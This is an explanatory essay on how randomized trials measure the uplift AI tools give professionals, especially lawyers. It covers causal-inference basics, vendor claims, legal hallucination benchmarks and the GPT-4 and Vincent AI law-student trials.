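# Designing trustworthy trials of AI assistance to experts

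## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the AI (the treatment arm), have similar participants do the same work without it (the control arm), and compare the results. The method comes from medicine, where doctors test drugs in randomized controlled trials. Since 2022, researchers have run such trials with programmers, lawyers and other professionals to find out whether AI makes them faster or better at their jobs. AI companies and governments use the same design to test whether a model would help an untrained person build a weapon or break into a computer network.

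Uplift is the change in human performance that access to the AI causes, relative to a stated comparison condition. It can be negative.

### The missing comparison

A lawyer uses an AI system to help her write a memo on whether a client can break a lease, and it takes her six hours. How much time the AI saved her depends on how long the same memo would have taken her without it, which nobody can observe. She can't measure this by writing the memo again unaided, because she already knows the cases, and a different memo might be easier or harder.

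Statisticians give each person two potential outcomes: Y(AI), her result with the AI, and Y(no AI), her result without it. Her uplift is Y(AI) minus Y(no AI), but only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Following Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

One person's uplift is therefore out of reach, but a group's average uplift is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we could see both outcomes for four lawyers:

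| Lawyer | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Ben | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Carla | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The AI saves two hours on average. Now let the lawyers choose for themselves. If Asha and Ben take up the AI because they are struggling, the users average 6.5 hours and the other two 5.5, so the AI appears to cost an hour. If Carla and Dev take it up because they like new tools, the users average 5.5 hours against 10.5, and the AI appears to save five. In general:

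*users' average − non-users' average = effect of the AI on the users + (what the users would have scored without it − what the non-users scored without it)*

The part in brackets is selection, the gap between the two groups that would exist even if nobody had AI. When Carla and Dev are the users, selection accounts for the whole five-hour difference, because the AI saves one of them an hour and slows the other down by an hour.

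Random assignment makes the bracket zero on average. There are six ways to give the AI to two of the four lawyers, and a fair draw makes each equally likely. The six comparisons give +1, 0, −2, −2, −4 and −5 hours, which average to the true figure of −2. A single draw can still be far off, but a large error is less likely with more lawyers.

### Difference, ratio and estimand

The averages of eight and six hours give a difference of −2 hours, a ratio of 0.75 and a percentage change of −25%. Fewer hours is better performance, so a negative difference here is a positive uplift. With a quality score, the signs would agree. The same result can also be expressed as output: memos per hour rise from 1/8 to 1/6, an increase of 33%. Because "25% less time" and "33% more output" describe the same result, it helps to check which one a headline uses. The choice of measure matters more with rare outcomes.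 If the share of people who complete a task rises from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100, it has increased by two percentage points and also doubled.

An average also hides the fact that the AI slowed Dev down. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) formally defines a system as achieving uplift only if every type of user gains. If the four lawyers stand for four types, the AI fails that test. Most trials use the average, partly because checking the stricter condition requires enough people of each type to compare separately.

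An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows whose average it is, on which tasks, with which AI, and compared with what. Together, these details define the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. One example is the average change in hours per research memo, for junior associates at large American law firms, from access to one named model version, compared with the firm's usual legal databases and no generative AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to specify the estimand before they collect data, because otherwise they can drift afterwards towards whichever quantity looks best. The "no AI" condition needs to be specified just as carefully. In safety trials, people in the control arm often have basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical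 and biological risk.

Laboratories and institutes use the word "uplift" differently, as *Principles and Guidelines* shows by comparing documents from 2024 and 2025. RAND, an American policy research institute, used it for any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic also had dangerous weapons in mind but gave no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom used the word, and then for the gain of one model version over another, without reference to human performance.

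AI companies set limits for their own models in documents called safety frameworks. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its limit at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes "material" to mean statistically significant and of meaningful size. Under that definition, a large and real effect can fail to count as material because the trial was too small to detect it.

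### Being offered AI and using it

People who are offered a tool do not always use it. Suppose a firm picks 100 of its 200 lawyers at random and offers them an AI system, which 70 use and 30 never open. If the AI saves each user an average of two hours per memo, the average saving across all 100 lawyers is 1.4 hours, and this is the difference the trial will find between the two groups. Statisticians call this effect of the offer the intention-to-treat effect. It is smaller than the two-hour effect of using the AI because the average includes the 30 lawyers who never opened it.

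To get the effect of using the AI from the effect of offering it, the analyst divides by the share of people who used the AI because of the offer, which gives 1.4 / 0.7 = 2 hours. This works only if the offer changed nothing for the thirty who ignored it. The analyst also has to account for use in the control arm. If twenty control lawyers use the AI anyway and save two hours each, the gap between the arms shrinks to one hour and the offer has raised use by only 50 percentage points, so the estimate is still 1 / 0.5 = 2 hours. Comparing the seventy users with everybody else would lose the benefit of randomization, because the seventy chose to use the AI. The two-hour estimate also may not apply to the thirty who stayed away, since they may have had good reason not to use it.

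*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial in 2023 and 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half were given access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the email, document and meeting software they already had. Giving workers access cut their time on email by 1.3 hours a week. For regular users, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31% of the 11.7 hours a week that the average worker had spent on email before.

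Dillon and colleagues counted workers as regular users if they used the tool in at least half the weeks. More than 90% of the workers with access tried it at least once, so counting any use would have made the two effects nearly equal. The choice of cut-off affects the 3.6-hour figure but not the 1.3-hour one. A worker who used Copilot in a third of the weeks counts as a non-user. If it saved her time too, the division attributes her savings to the regular users and makes their figure too high.

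Whether the effect of offering a tool or the effect of using it matters more depends on the decision at hand. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments on GitHub Copilot with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The 2022–23 version they tested completed code as the developer typed. Adopting it took almost no effort, yet 30 to 40% of the developers never tried it. A manager who plans to offer a tool without requiring it can expect roughly the effect of the offer. Cui and colleagues suggest that the effect of use may become the better guide as adoption spreads.

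### Benchmarks, surveys and usage data

Much of what passes for evidence about AI assistance comes from other methods, which lack one or other half of the comparison.

Uplift is the difference between human scores with the AI and without it. A benchmark tests the model alone on a fixed set of questions, so it cannot show what happens when a lawyer asks the model the wrong question or fails to notice that its answer is wrong. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) urges developers to publish scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the human with the AI, along with confidence intervals.

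Surveys record what people believe. A lawyer who reports that AI saves her two hours a memo is guessing how long the memo would have taken without it.

Usage data record what people did, but without an assigned comparison group. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that productivity rose by 61.3% among engineers who used an AI tool heavily and fell by 11.4% among those who used it little, and describes the gap of 72.7 percentage points as a robust treatment effect. The analysis matched the groups on earlier performance, but an engineer with a lot of code to write that quarter will both finish more work and use the assistant more. The 11.4% fall among engineers who used the tool little is also hard to attribute to the tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's drive to double its output, more cautiously treats the link between accumulated AI use and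 output as an association, because productive developers accumulate use faster.

Cui and colleagues ran both randomized and non-randomized comparisons at the same companies. Their main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are finished pieces of code submitted for review. In the non-randomized comparison, adopting the tool was associated with 6.24% more pull requests, after adjusting for each developer's earlier output. The estimate based on random assignment was 26.08%. At Accenture, the non-randomized estimate was higher, at 52.65%, compared with a randomized estimate of 17.94% that was not distinguishable from zero.

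The non-random figures were not necessarily wrong by those amounts. The randomized estimate of 26.08% has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46% and barely includes the lower figure. The two methods also average over somewhat different developers. But the non-random estimate had a standard error of only 1.72 points, so anyone judging by precision alone would have trusted it more, even though a small standard error doesn't rule out selection bias.

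### Four kinds of validity

Randomization deals with selection, and a trial can mislead in other ways. Methodologists commonly sort these under four headings.

Construct validity is how well a study's measurements match what its designers want to know. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines a classroom trial in which access to a chatbot raised normalized scores on practice problems by 0.137 but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, by 0.054. The practice scores alone would therefore have been a poor measure of learning.

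Internal validity is the degree to which access to the AI, and nothing else, caused the difference between the arms. It is reduced if lawyers in the control arm use a chatbot on their phones, or if the treatment arm gets a training course along with the AI.

External validity is whether the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and systems. A study of law students doing a short exercise with last year's model may be a poor guide to how much a newer model helps senior partners in their work.

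Statistical validity (in full, statistical conclusion validity) is whether the data support the conclusion. A trial with thirty people in each arm has roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, so a null result is weak evidence that there was no effect.

### What people who run these trials report

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how uplift studies go in practice, in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. They approached 53 people with experience of such studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven tried in some way to gauge worst-case misuse. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000 participants.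 Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Most interviewees were American, and only one worked at an AI company, although AI companies rely on such trials when deciding what to release.

Their main finding is that AI makes the assumptions behind the calculation hard to meet. Y(AI) has a single value only if the AI stays the same throughout the study, and Y(no AI) only if working without AI is clearly defined. One participant's access also must not change another's result. The interviewees had trouble with all three assumptions. One, who was designing a cybersecurity study, saw a publicly available model start refusing far more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. Another expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but perhaps a lot for the same person after six months of practice.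 AI is also now built into ordinary software that a control group would use.

Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties into nine challenges and judged only one, models changing mid-study, to be specific to language models. The other eight have precedents in older trials, but the team considered the standard remedies inadequate for four of them: choosing a control condition, uneven skill with AI, leakage between the arms, and participants' expectations. They also judged "uplift" a misnomer because some trials show no improvement from AI access.

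They left statistical validity out of their scheme on the grounds that interviewees raised other kinds of problems. This is a little surprising, because in a simple two-arm trial with the median sample of 110, the chance of detecting the effect of 0.4 standard deviations mentioned above is only slightly better than even.

One interviewee complained that a trial measures how well people do with a particular model today, but those deciding whether to release it often want to know how well users will do with it a few years later, when they are much better at using AI.

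## What sellers of AI tools claim and what evidence they offer

Law firms usually hear about an AI tool from its seller before anyone has run a trial of it, and much of the sales pitch is about uplift. A vLex executive said in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release about the legal assistant Vincent AI, that "lawyers who use it are already outperforming lawyers who don't." Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, advertises a tool that can "save hours or even days" by searching the laws of all fifty states at once. Its rival LexisNexis promises the same kind of survey in minutes instead of weeks. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) quote both advertisements in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. Thomson Reuters' *How consumer AI tools create hidden malpractice risks for law firms* puts the accuracy of the company's assistant CoCounsel Legal above 95%, against 60 to 70% for consumer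 tools. The company names no test behind either number, so readers can't tell whether they refer to citations, whole answers or something else.

Where sellers do offer evidence, it is usually of one of these kinds:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonial | The tool helped at least one person | Too high, because the seller picks whom to quote |
| Usage count | People have access, or keep coming back | Too high if readers take popularity for benefit |
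| Self-reported hours saved | What users believe | Usually too high |
| Commissioned return-on-investment report | What the saved hours would be worth if the estimate of hours is right | Too high, because it inherits the error in the hours |
| Benchmark | How well the tool alone does on fixed tasks | Either way, because it leaves out both the user's mistakes and the user's corrections |
| Seller's own trial | Uplift, if the design is sound | Too high, because the seller picks the tasks and decides whether to publish |
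| Independent trial that the seller quotes | Uplift for the people, tasks and version in the trial | Too high in the quotation, even if the trial is fair |

vLex counts more than two million users, but that figure covers everyone who uses the company's databases, including librarians and government departments, and not just the lawyers who use Vincent AI. A return-on-investment report adds arithmetic to what customers report. Suppose a firm's lawyers believe they save four hours a week, the true saving is two, and the report values an hour at $300. The report credits the tool with $1,200 per lawyer per week. The real figure is at most $600, and only if the lawyers sell the freed hours to clients.

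Trials by sellers can be good. Microsoft researchers co-wrote the Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues, which reported both the small effect of being offered Copilot and the larger effect for regular users. Selective quotation is harder to guard against. vLex's press release quotes a randomized trial of its tool Vincent AI. LawSites reported that a general-purpose model in the same trial improved quality more than Vincent AI did, but the release omits this result.

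*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test Thomson Reuters ran of its own tool, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 complex assignments. The tool finished each in under eight minutes, and experienced attorneys preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. The comparison figure, six hours per assignment, is an estimate of how long a lawyer would take. The eight minutes also exclude the time a lawyer would spend reading and checking the result, which could be considerable for assignments of this size.

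### "Hallucination-free" legal research

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and sellers of legal tools have offered retrieval-augmented generation as the solution. A tool that uses this method first searches a legal database, then passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" in 2023. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said the method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

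Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Stanford, tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running any, so that nobody could later select the ones on which the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 turned on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024 the team put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database. Legal experts scored every answer by hand. Another scorer, who had not seen their labels, scored a sample of 48 and agreed with them on 85%.

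The result depends on what counts as a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues counted any answer that contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Sellers sometimes used the word only for invented sources. When the team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case by a different judge. Because the link worked, the citation was hallucination-free, but only in the narrower sense.

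By the broader definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives a figure of 43% for GPT-4. Retrieval therefore seems to help, but a tool can also have a low hallucination rate because it often fails to answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and accurate ones to about a fifth, while Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65%. Longer answers also have more room for at least one error, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

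These rates refute the claim that the tools had eliminated hallucination. A firm can't infer from them how often its own lawyers will get a false answer, because the team deliberately chose hard questions and nobody outside the companies knows what lawyers typically ask. The test also didn't involve a lawyer who might open the cited case and notice the mistake.

Later tests used other tasks, so they can't show whether the 2024 rates have fallen. Afane and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Stanford test, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool produced 596 false positives, and Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions on the official list. The team's own research tool scored 83%, or 92% after they found that many of its apparent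 errors were correct findings of laws that government attorneys had missed. They did not fully correct the commercial scores the same way. But in a sample of three questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were right, so a full correction would probably not have raised its score much. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the team had to cut the context they gave it.

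*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight research systems built from two search methods and four language models. Depending on the system, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. None of the eight is a commercial product, but the spread shows that the label "retrieval-augmented" is little help in judging a tool's reliability.

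Citations to real cases that don't support the point are now a large part of the problem. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include such a citation. The tracker counts only errors that somebody caught, and it can't show how common they are because it doesn't record the total number of filings. Demir tested language models more directly by giving them passages from court opinions and asking which of several holdings the court was citing. In 1,670 of the items, Demir removed the right holding and added a "none of these" option. Six general-purpose models still picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86% of those items.

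Thomson Reuters has since moved towards the broader definition. Alexander writes that citing a real case for a claim it doesn't support can be more dangerous than inventing a case, because everything looks credible. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes a "Verify" function, launched in February 2026, that puts each assertion beside the relevant source passages. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the lawyer still has to read those passages. An accurate count of hours saved has to include the time spent reading them.

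### When a model outscores lawyers

Sellers also quote benchmarks that compare their tools with people. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published the *Vals Legal AI Report* in February 2025. Law firms supplied more than 500 sample questions with ideal answers, and an outsourcing company recruited "average" independent lawyers to set the baseline. The lawyers had two weeks to answer the questions without generative AI. They believed they were doing ordinary client work, which kept them from trying harder than usual. A language model scored the answers against checklists.

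Each seller chose its own tasks and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew after Vals had written the report. Harvey, a legal AI startup, pulled out of a task on searching company filings, and vLex out of one on building chronologies. These are the scores, in percent, for the three best-known tools that remained:

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
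| Data extraction | 71.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Questions about documents | 70.1 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 94.8 |
| Summarization | 50.3 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 72.1 |
| Marking up contracts | 79.7 | not entered | 53.6 | 65.0 |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7 | not entered | 64.8 | 77.8 |
| Chronologies | 80.2 | 78.0 | withdrew | 80.2 |

Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* claims that CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than ten points on each of its four tasks, but it did so on only two. It led by 2.1 points on extraction and trailed by 2.2 on chronologies, though its average lead across the four tasks was more than ten points. Thomson Reuters also calls CoCounsel's average of 79.5% the highest of any participant, but Harvey averaged 80.6% on the same four tasks. Harvey's overall average is lower because it also entered contract markup, where every tool did worse than the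 lawyers. vLex's press release claims that Vincent AI matched or beat the lawyers on four tasks out of five. That is fair if Vincent AI's 69.2 on one task counts as matching the lawyers' 71.1, which the margins of error allow, but the release doesn't mention that Vincent AI lost the fifth task by 26 points.

Vals AI published a follow-up on legal research, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers to 200 questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored 74 to 78%, and lawyers from one American firm, working without generative AI, scored 69%. Vals suggests that the lawyers lost marks partly because their shorter answers left out some elements of the reference answers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial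 Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major seller took part and then declined to have its results published. If sellers withdraw when they score poorly, the published scores overstate how well legal AI performs as a whole. Vals discloses in both reports that some of the participants are its customers.

Alexi, one of the sellers that did not withdraw, described its 80% accuracy against the lawyers' 71% as a "13% relative advantage". It also said that ChatGPT had failed to respond four times as often as its own product. Both claims are arithmetically correct, but the second is based on only eight unanswered questions for ChatGPT and two for Alexi.

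Vals did not test lawyers with the tools, so even perfectly measured scores would leave the uplift unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer and a model answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer right | 60 | 10 |
| Lawyer wrong | 18 | 12 |

The model scores 78 and the lawyer 70. If she sees both answers and always picks the right one when they differ, she scores 88. If she always defers to the model, she scores 78, and if she ignores it, she stays at 70. If she gives up the ten answers that only she got right and keeps her wrong answers on the eighteen that only the model got right, she scores 60. The same benchmark result is compatible with an uplift anywhere from −10 to +18 points, depending on how well she can tell a good answer from a bad one. The time she spends also depends on how long she takes to judge the answers. Vals AI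 doesn't account for this judgment when it writes that CoCounsel's sub-minute responses "enable immediate productivity gains".

### Gains that users report themselves

Asking people who have used the tool does not fully solve this problem, because they still have to guess how they would have done without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an unusually detailed survey of such guesses in May 2026. It surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April. They are not lawyers, but sellers rely on the same kind of guess when they advertise hours saved.

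In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The median answers implied that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question.

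Gains in speed and value can differ even if everyone answers accurately, because people take on different work once AI makes it faster to do. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, at her usual speed, and ten hours building dashboards with AI that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI the week's output would have taken 120 hours, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have spent 90 hours on dashboards. If they are worth only as much to her as 30 hours of usual work, the value of her output has risen from 40 hours' worth to 60, or 1.5 times. A seller who asks customers about hours saved is likely to get the threefold figure.

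METR gives several reasons to doubt even the value figures. In its own trial in early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of the people it emailed for the survey responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, though they may have overcorrected or had different work. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value measures. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

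The median could still be right, and METR considers true gains of that size plausible. METR can't say how far surveys exaggerate in general, because most experiments tested older AI than the surveys asked about. The median respondent would also give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is consistent with a large benefit. METR treats this as weak evidence, because an employee's willingness to pay is a poor guide to what the employer gains.

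AI companies also use self-reports from their own staff. According to METR, the surveys in Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes on a model's tests and risks at release) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and a poll for its Mythos model had 130. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, likewise found that self-reports differ from independent measurements and that gains shrink when studies measure more of the work. It puts vendors' publications in its lowest tier of evidence.

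### The sellers' reply

Sellers object that independent tests are out of date by the time they are published and don't reflect how professionals work. Both objections have some merit. The Stanford team ran its questions in spring 2024 and published in a journal in April 2025. A year later, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advised caution with the results because the products had changed. According to Steptoe, CoCounsel began on OpenAI's GPT-4 and now runs on Anthropic's Claude. Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that traditional benchmarks fail when the task is a whole workflow, such as reading a complaint, researching the defences and writing to the client. Vals concedes that lawyers don't do research by asking a question once, with no follow-up.

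The lag affects favourable results just as much, so a seller who dismisses the 2024 error rates as old can't rely on a trial of an early 2025 version to sell the current one. Sellers also cause some of the delay by restricting access to their tools, which is why Magesh and colleagues had to enter every question by hand. Westlaw's tool was not generally available to researchers.

The lack of evidence from real workflows is a reason to run a trial in which lawyers use the current version of the tool on realistic matters. Thomson Reuters' own benchmark has more realistic assignments than most, but it tests the tool without a lawyer using it.

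### Turning a slogan into a question

vLex's statement that "lawyers who use it are already outperforming lawyers who don't" could be true even if Vincent AI helped nobody, because better lawyers or richer firms might be quicker to buy it. It also leaves open which lawyers, at what work, with which version, and by what measure. A version that a trial could answer would be:

*Among associates in their first five years at American litigation firms, does access to Vincent AI, in the version on sale on a stated date, reduce the average hours it takes to produce a research memo that a supervising partner would accept, including time spent checking citations, compared with the firm's usual legal databases and no generative AI?*

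A trial would assign access at random, and the partners would judge the memos without knowing which lawyers had access. It would measure the hours until a memo is acceptable, so that a fast but careless draft doesn't count as a gain. If a firm's lawyers already have a general-purpose chatbot, the trial should use that chatbot as the comparison instead of "no generative AI", and the answer could well change from yes to no.

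## The randomized trials of AI help to lawyers

Researchers have mostly studied questions like this one with law students, who cost less than associates and have more free time. The two trials that bear most directly on sellers' claims tested GPT-4 in 2023 and vLex's Vincent AI in 2024. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, worked on both.

### GPT-4 and four assignments

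Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran what they describe as the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. In the summer of 2023 they paid 60 students and new graduates of Minnesota's law school a flat $300 each. The students watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4, practised on sample problems, and then did four assignments at home, always in the same order:

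- a complaint to start a federal lawsuit, with the elements of each claim supplied (up to five hours);
- a two-page contract between a homeowner and a housepainter (two hours);
- a one-page section of an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk, the only assignment that required legal research (one hour);
- a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product, based on four supplied cases (five hours).

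The instructions told students to imagine a client who is concerned about the bill, and to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervising attorney. Students recorded their own time. For each assignment, one professor graded all the answers against a fixed rubric, without knowing who had used GPT-4.

A random draw split the students into two groups. Group A used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and Group B used it for the handbook and the memo. These are the average results, with grades on a four-point scale and changes calculated before rounding:

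| Assignment | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Change | Minutes without | Minutes with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | +0.17 | 161 | 122 | −24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | +0.24 | 70 | 48 | −32% |
| Handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.07 | 37 | 29 | −21% |
| Memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.07 | 244 | 216 | −12% |

All four time savings are statistically significant. Together, the four assignments took 512 minutes without GPT-4 and 415 with it, a saving of 19%. The only statistically significant grade change was on the contract, and it was about two thirds of the step from a B to a B+.

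The trial's design makes it hard to establish that GPT-4 helps with complaints and contracts but not with handbooks and memos, because the same thirty people (Group A) supplied the GPT-4 answers for both assignments on which it seemed to help. Suppose GPT-4 raises every grade by 0.1, and Group A's students happen to be 0.1 better than Group B's. GPT-4 would then appear to add 0.2 on the complaint and the contract, and nothing on the other two. The actual averages are 0.205 and zero. Choi and colleagues checked that the groups had nearly identical first-semester grades, but with groups this small a gap of 0.1 could easily remain. Averaging over all four assignments roughly cancels any such gap and gives a gain of 0.10, or a third of the step from B to B+.

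The students' own ratings are one piece of evidence that GPT-4's effect really differed between assignments. Before they knew their grades, the students rated how much GPT-4 had helped with each of the four assignments, and their ratings put the assignments in the same order as the grade changes did.

Twenty-two students dropped out during the trial. The professors filled most of their places from a waiting list, and 59 students finished. The replacements kept the sample size up, but the groups stayed comparable only if quitting had nothing to do with which group a student was in.

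Choi and colleagues call their results "almost certainly" a lower bound on what AI can do for the efficiency of legal services, because the students had only a few hours of training and the tools have improved since. The version of GPT-4 in the trial returned errors if a student pasted in more than two or three pages of text. These are good reasons to expect more from newer AI, but other differences between the trial and legal practice could make the gains smaller. The flat fee rewarded students for finishing early, whereas a lawyer who bills by the hour earns more by taking longer, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Where GPT-4 improved grades, it helped the weaker students most, so experienced lawyers might gain less than these students did.

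### Vincent AI and o1-preview

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool in October and early November 2024. Vincent AI combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with searches of vLex's legal database and ready-made prompts for common legal tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview had no legal database but was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at some length before answering.

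The team recruited 127 second- and third-year students from the law schools at Minnesota and Michigan. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, working lawyers helped to develop the six assignments, which included an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint and a contract. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in this rotation:

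| Assignments | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
| 2 and 5 | Vincent AI | No AI | o1-preview |
| 3 and 6 | o1-preview | Vincent AI | No AI |

Because of the rotation, an unusually strong group raises the scores of all three conditions once the six assignments are averaged. On any single assignment, the comparison is still between different people, with about 42 in each condition.

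Law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and the team averaged the five scores to measure overall quality. Students reported how many minutes they worked. The team measured productivity as quality points per minute, a ratio that can rise by more than the separate changes in quality and time suggest.

The fullest breakdown by tool comes from the working paper of March 2025, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025):

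| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four of the six assignments | +8% to +15% | +10% to +28% |
| Time, on five of the six | −14% to −37% | −12% to −28% |
| Productivity, on five of the six | +38% to +115% | +34% to +140% |

The ranges run from the smallest effect on any assignment to the largest, so they are not margins of error. Much of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organization and professionalism. The o1-preview model also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except for o1-preview on the analysis of a complaint, where one supplied document contained everything the student needed.

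Neither tool improved the quality of the only contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement. In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 had raised grades most on the contract assignment, so the two trials together give little evidence that AI suits one branch of legal work better than another.

An early abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Schwarcz and colleagues, gives the two ranges of productivity gains shown in the table. By the end of 2025, the working paper had replaced them with a single range for both tools, 50% to 130%, which the 2026 journal version repeats. The abstracts don't explain the change or name the sixth assignment, on which productivity did not significantly improve. The later range is the one to cite, but it can't be used to rank the tools. The separate figures for quality and time may also have changed in the revision.

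### The plan and the published result

*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024) was registered on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after the trial's listed end. The entry therefore can't prove that the researchers chose their outcomes before they had any data, which limits what readers can learn by comparing the registered plan with the reported results.

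The paper reports the same three main outcomes as the entry (quality, time and productivity), but its sample is 17% smaller. The entry lists 153 students, 51 in each group, and the paper has 127. If the missing 26 started and gave up, it would matter which conditions they were working under when they quit.

The registration also describes any comparison with the GPT-4 trial as exploratory, because the two trials used different assignments, but the published abstract calls the improvement in quality "a marked contrast" with research on older models. Newer models probably did help more, but the trials also differed in their students, graders and scales. In 2023, GPT-4 raised the contract's score by 0.24 from a base of 3.00. That 8% gain equals the bottom of Vincent AI's range.

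### What vLex made of the trial

vLex's press release of March 2025 quotes the working paper accurately. It gives Vincent AI's productivity gain as 38% to 115%, correct at the time. It also gives the number of hallucinations that the researchers found in each condition: three in work done with Vincent AI, four in work done without AI and eleven in work done with o1-preview.

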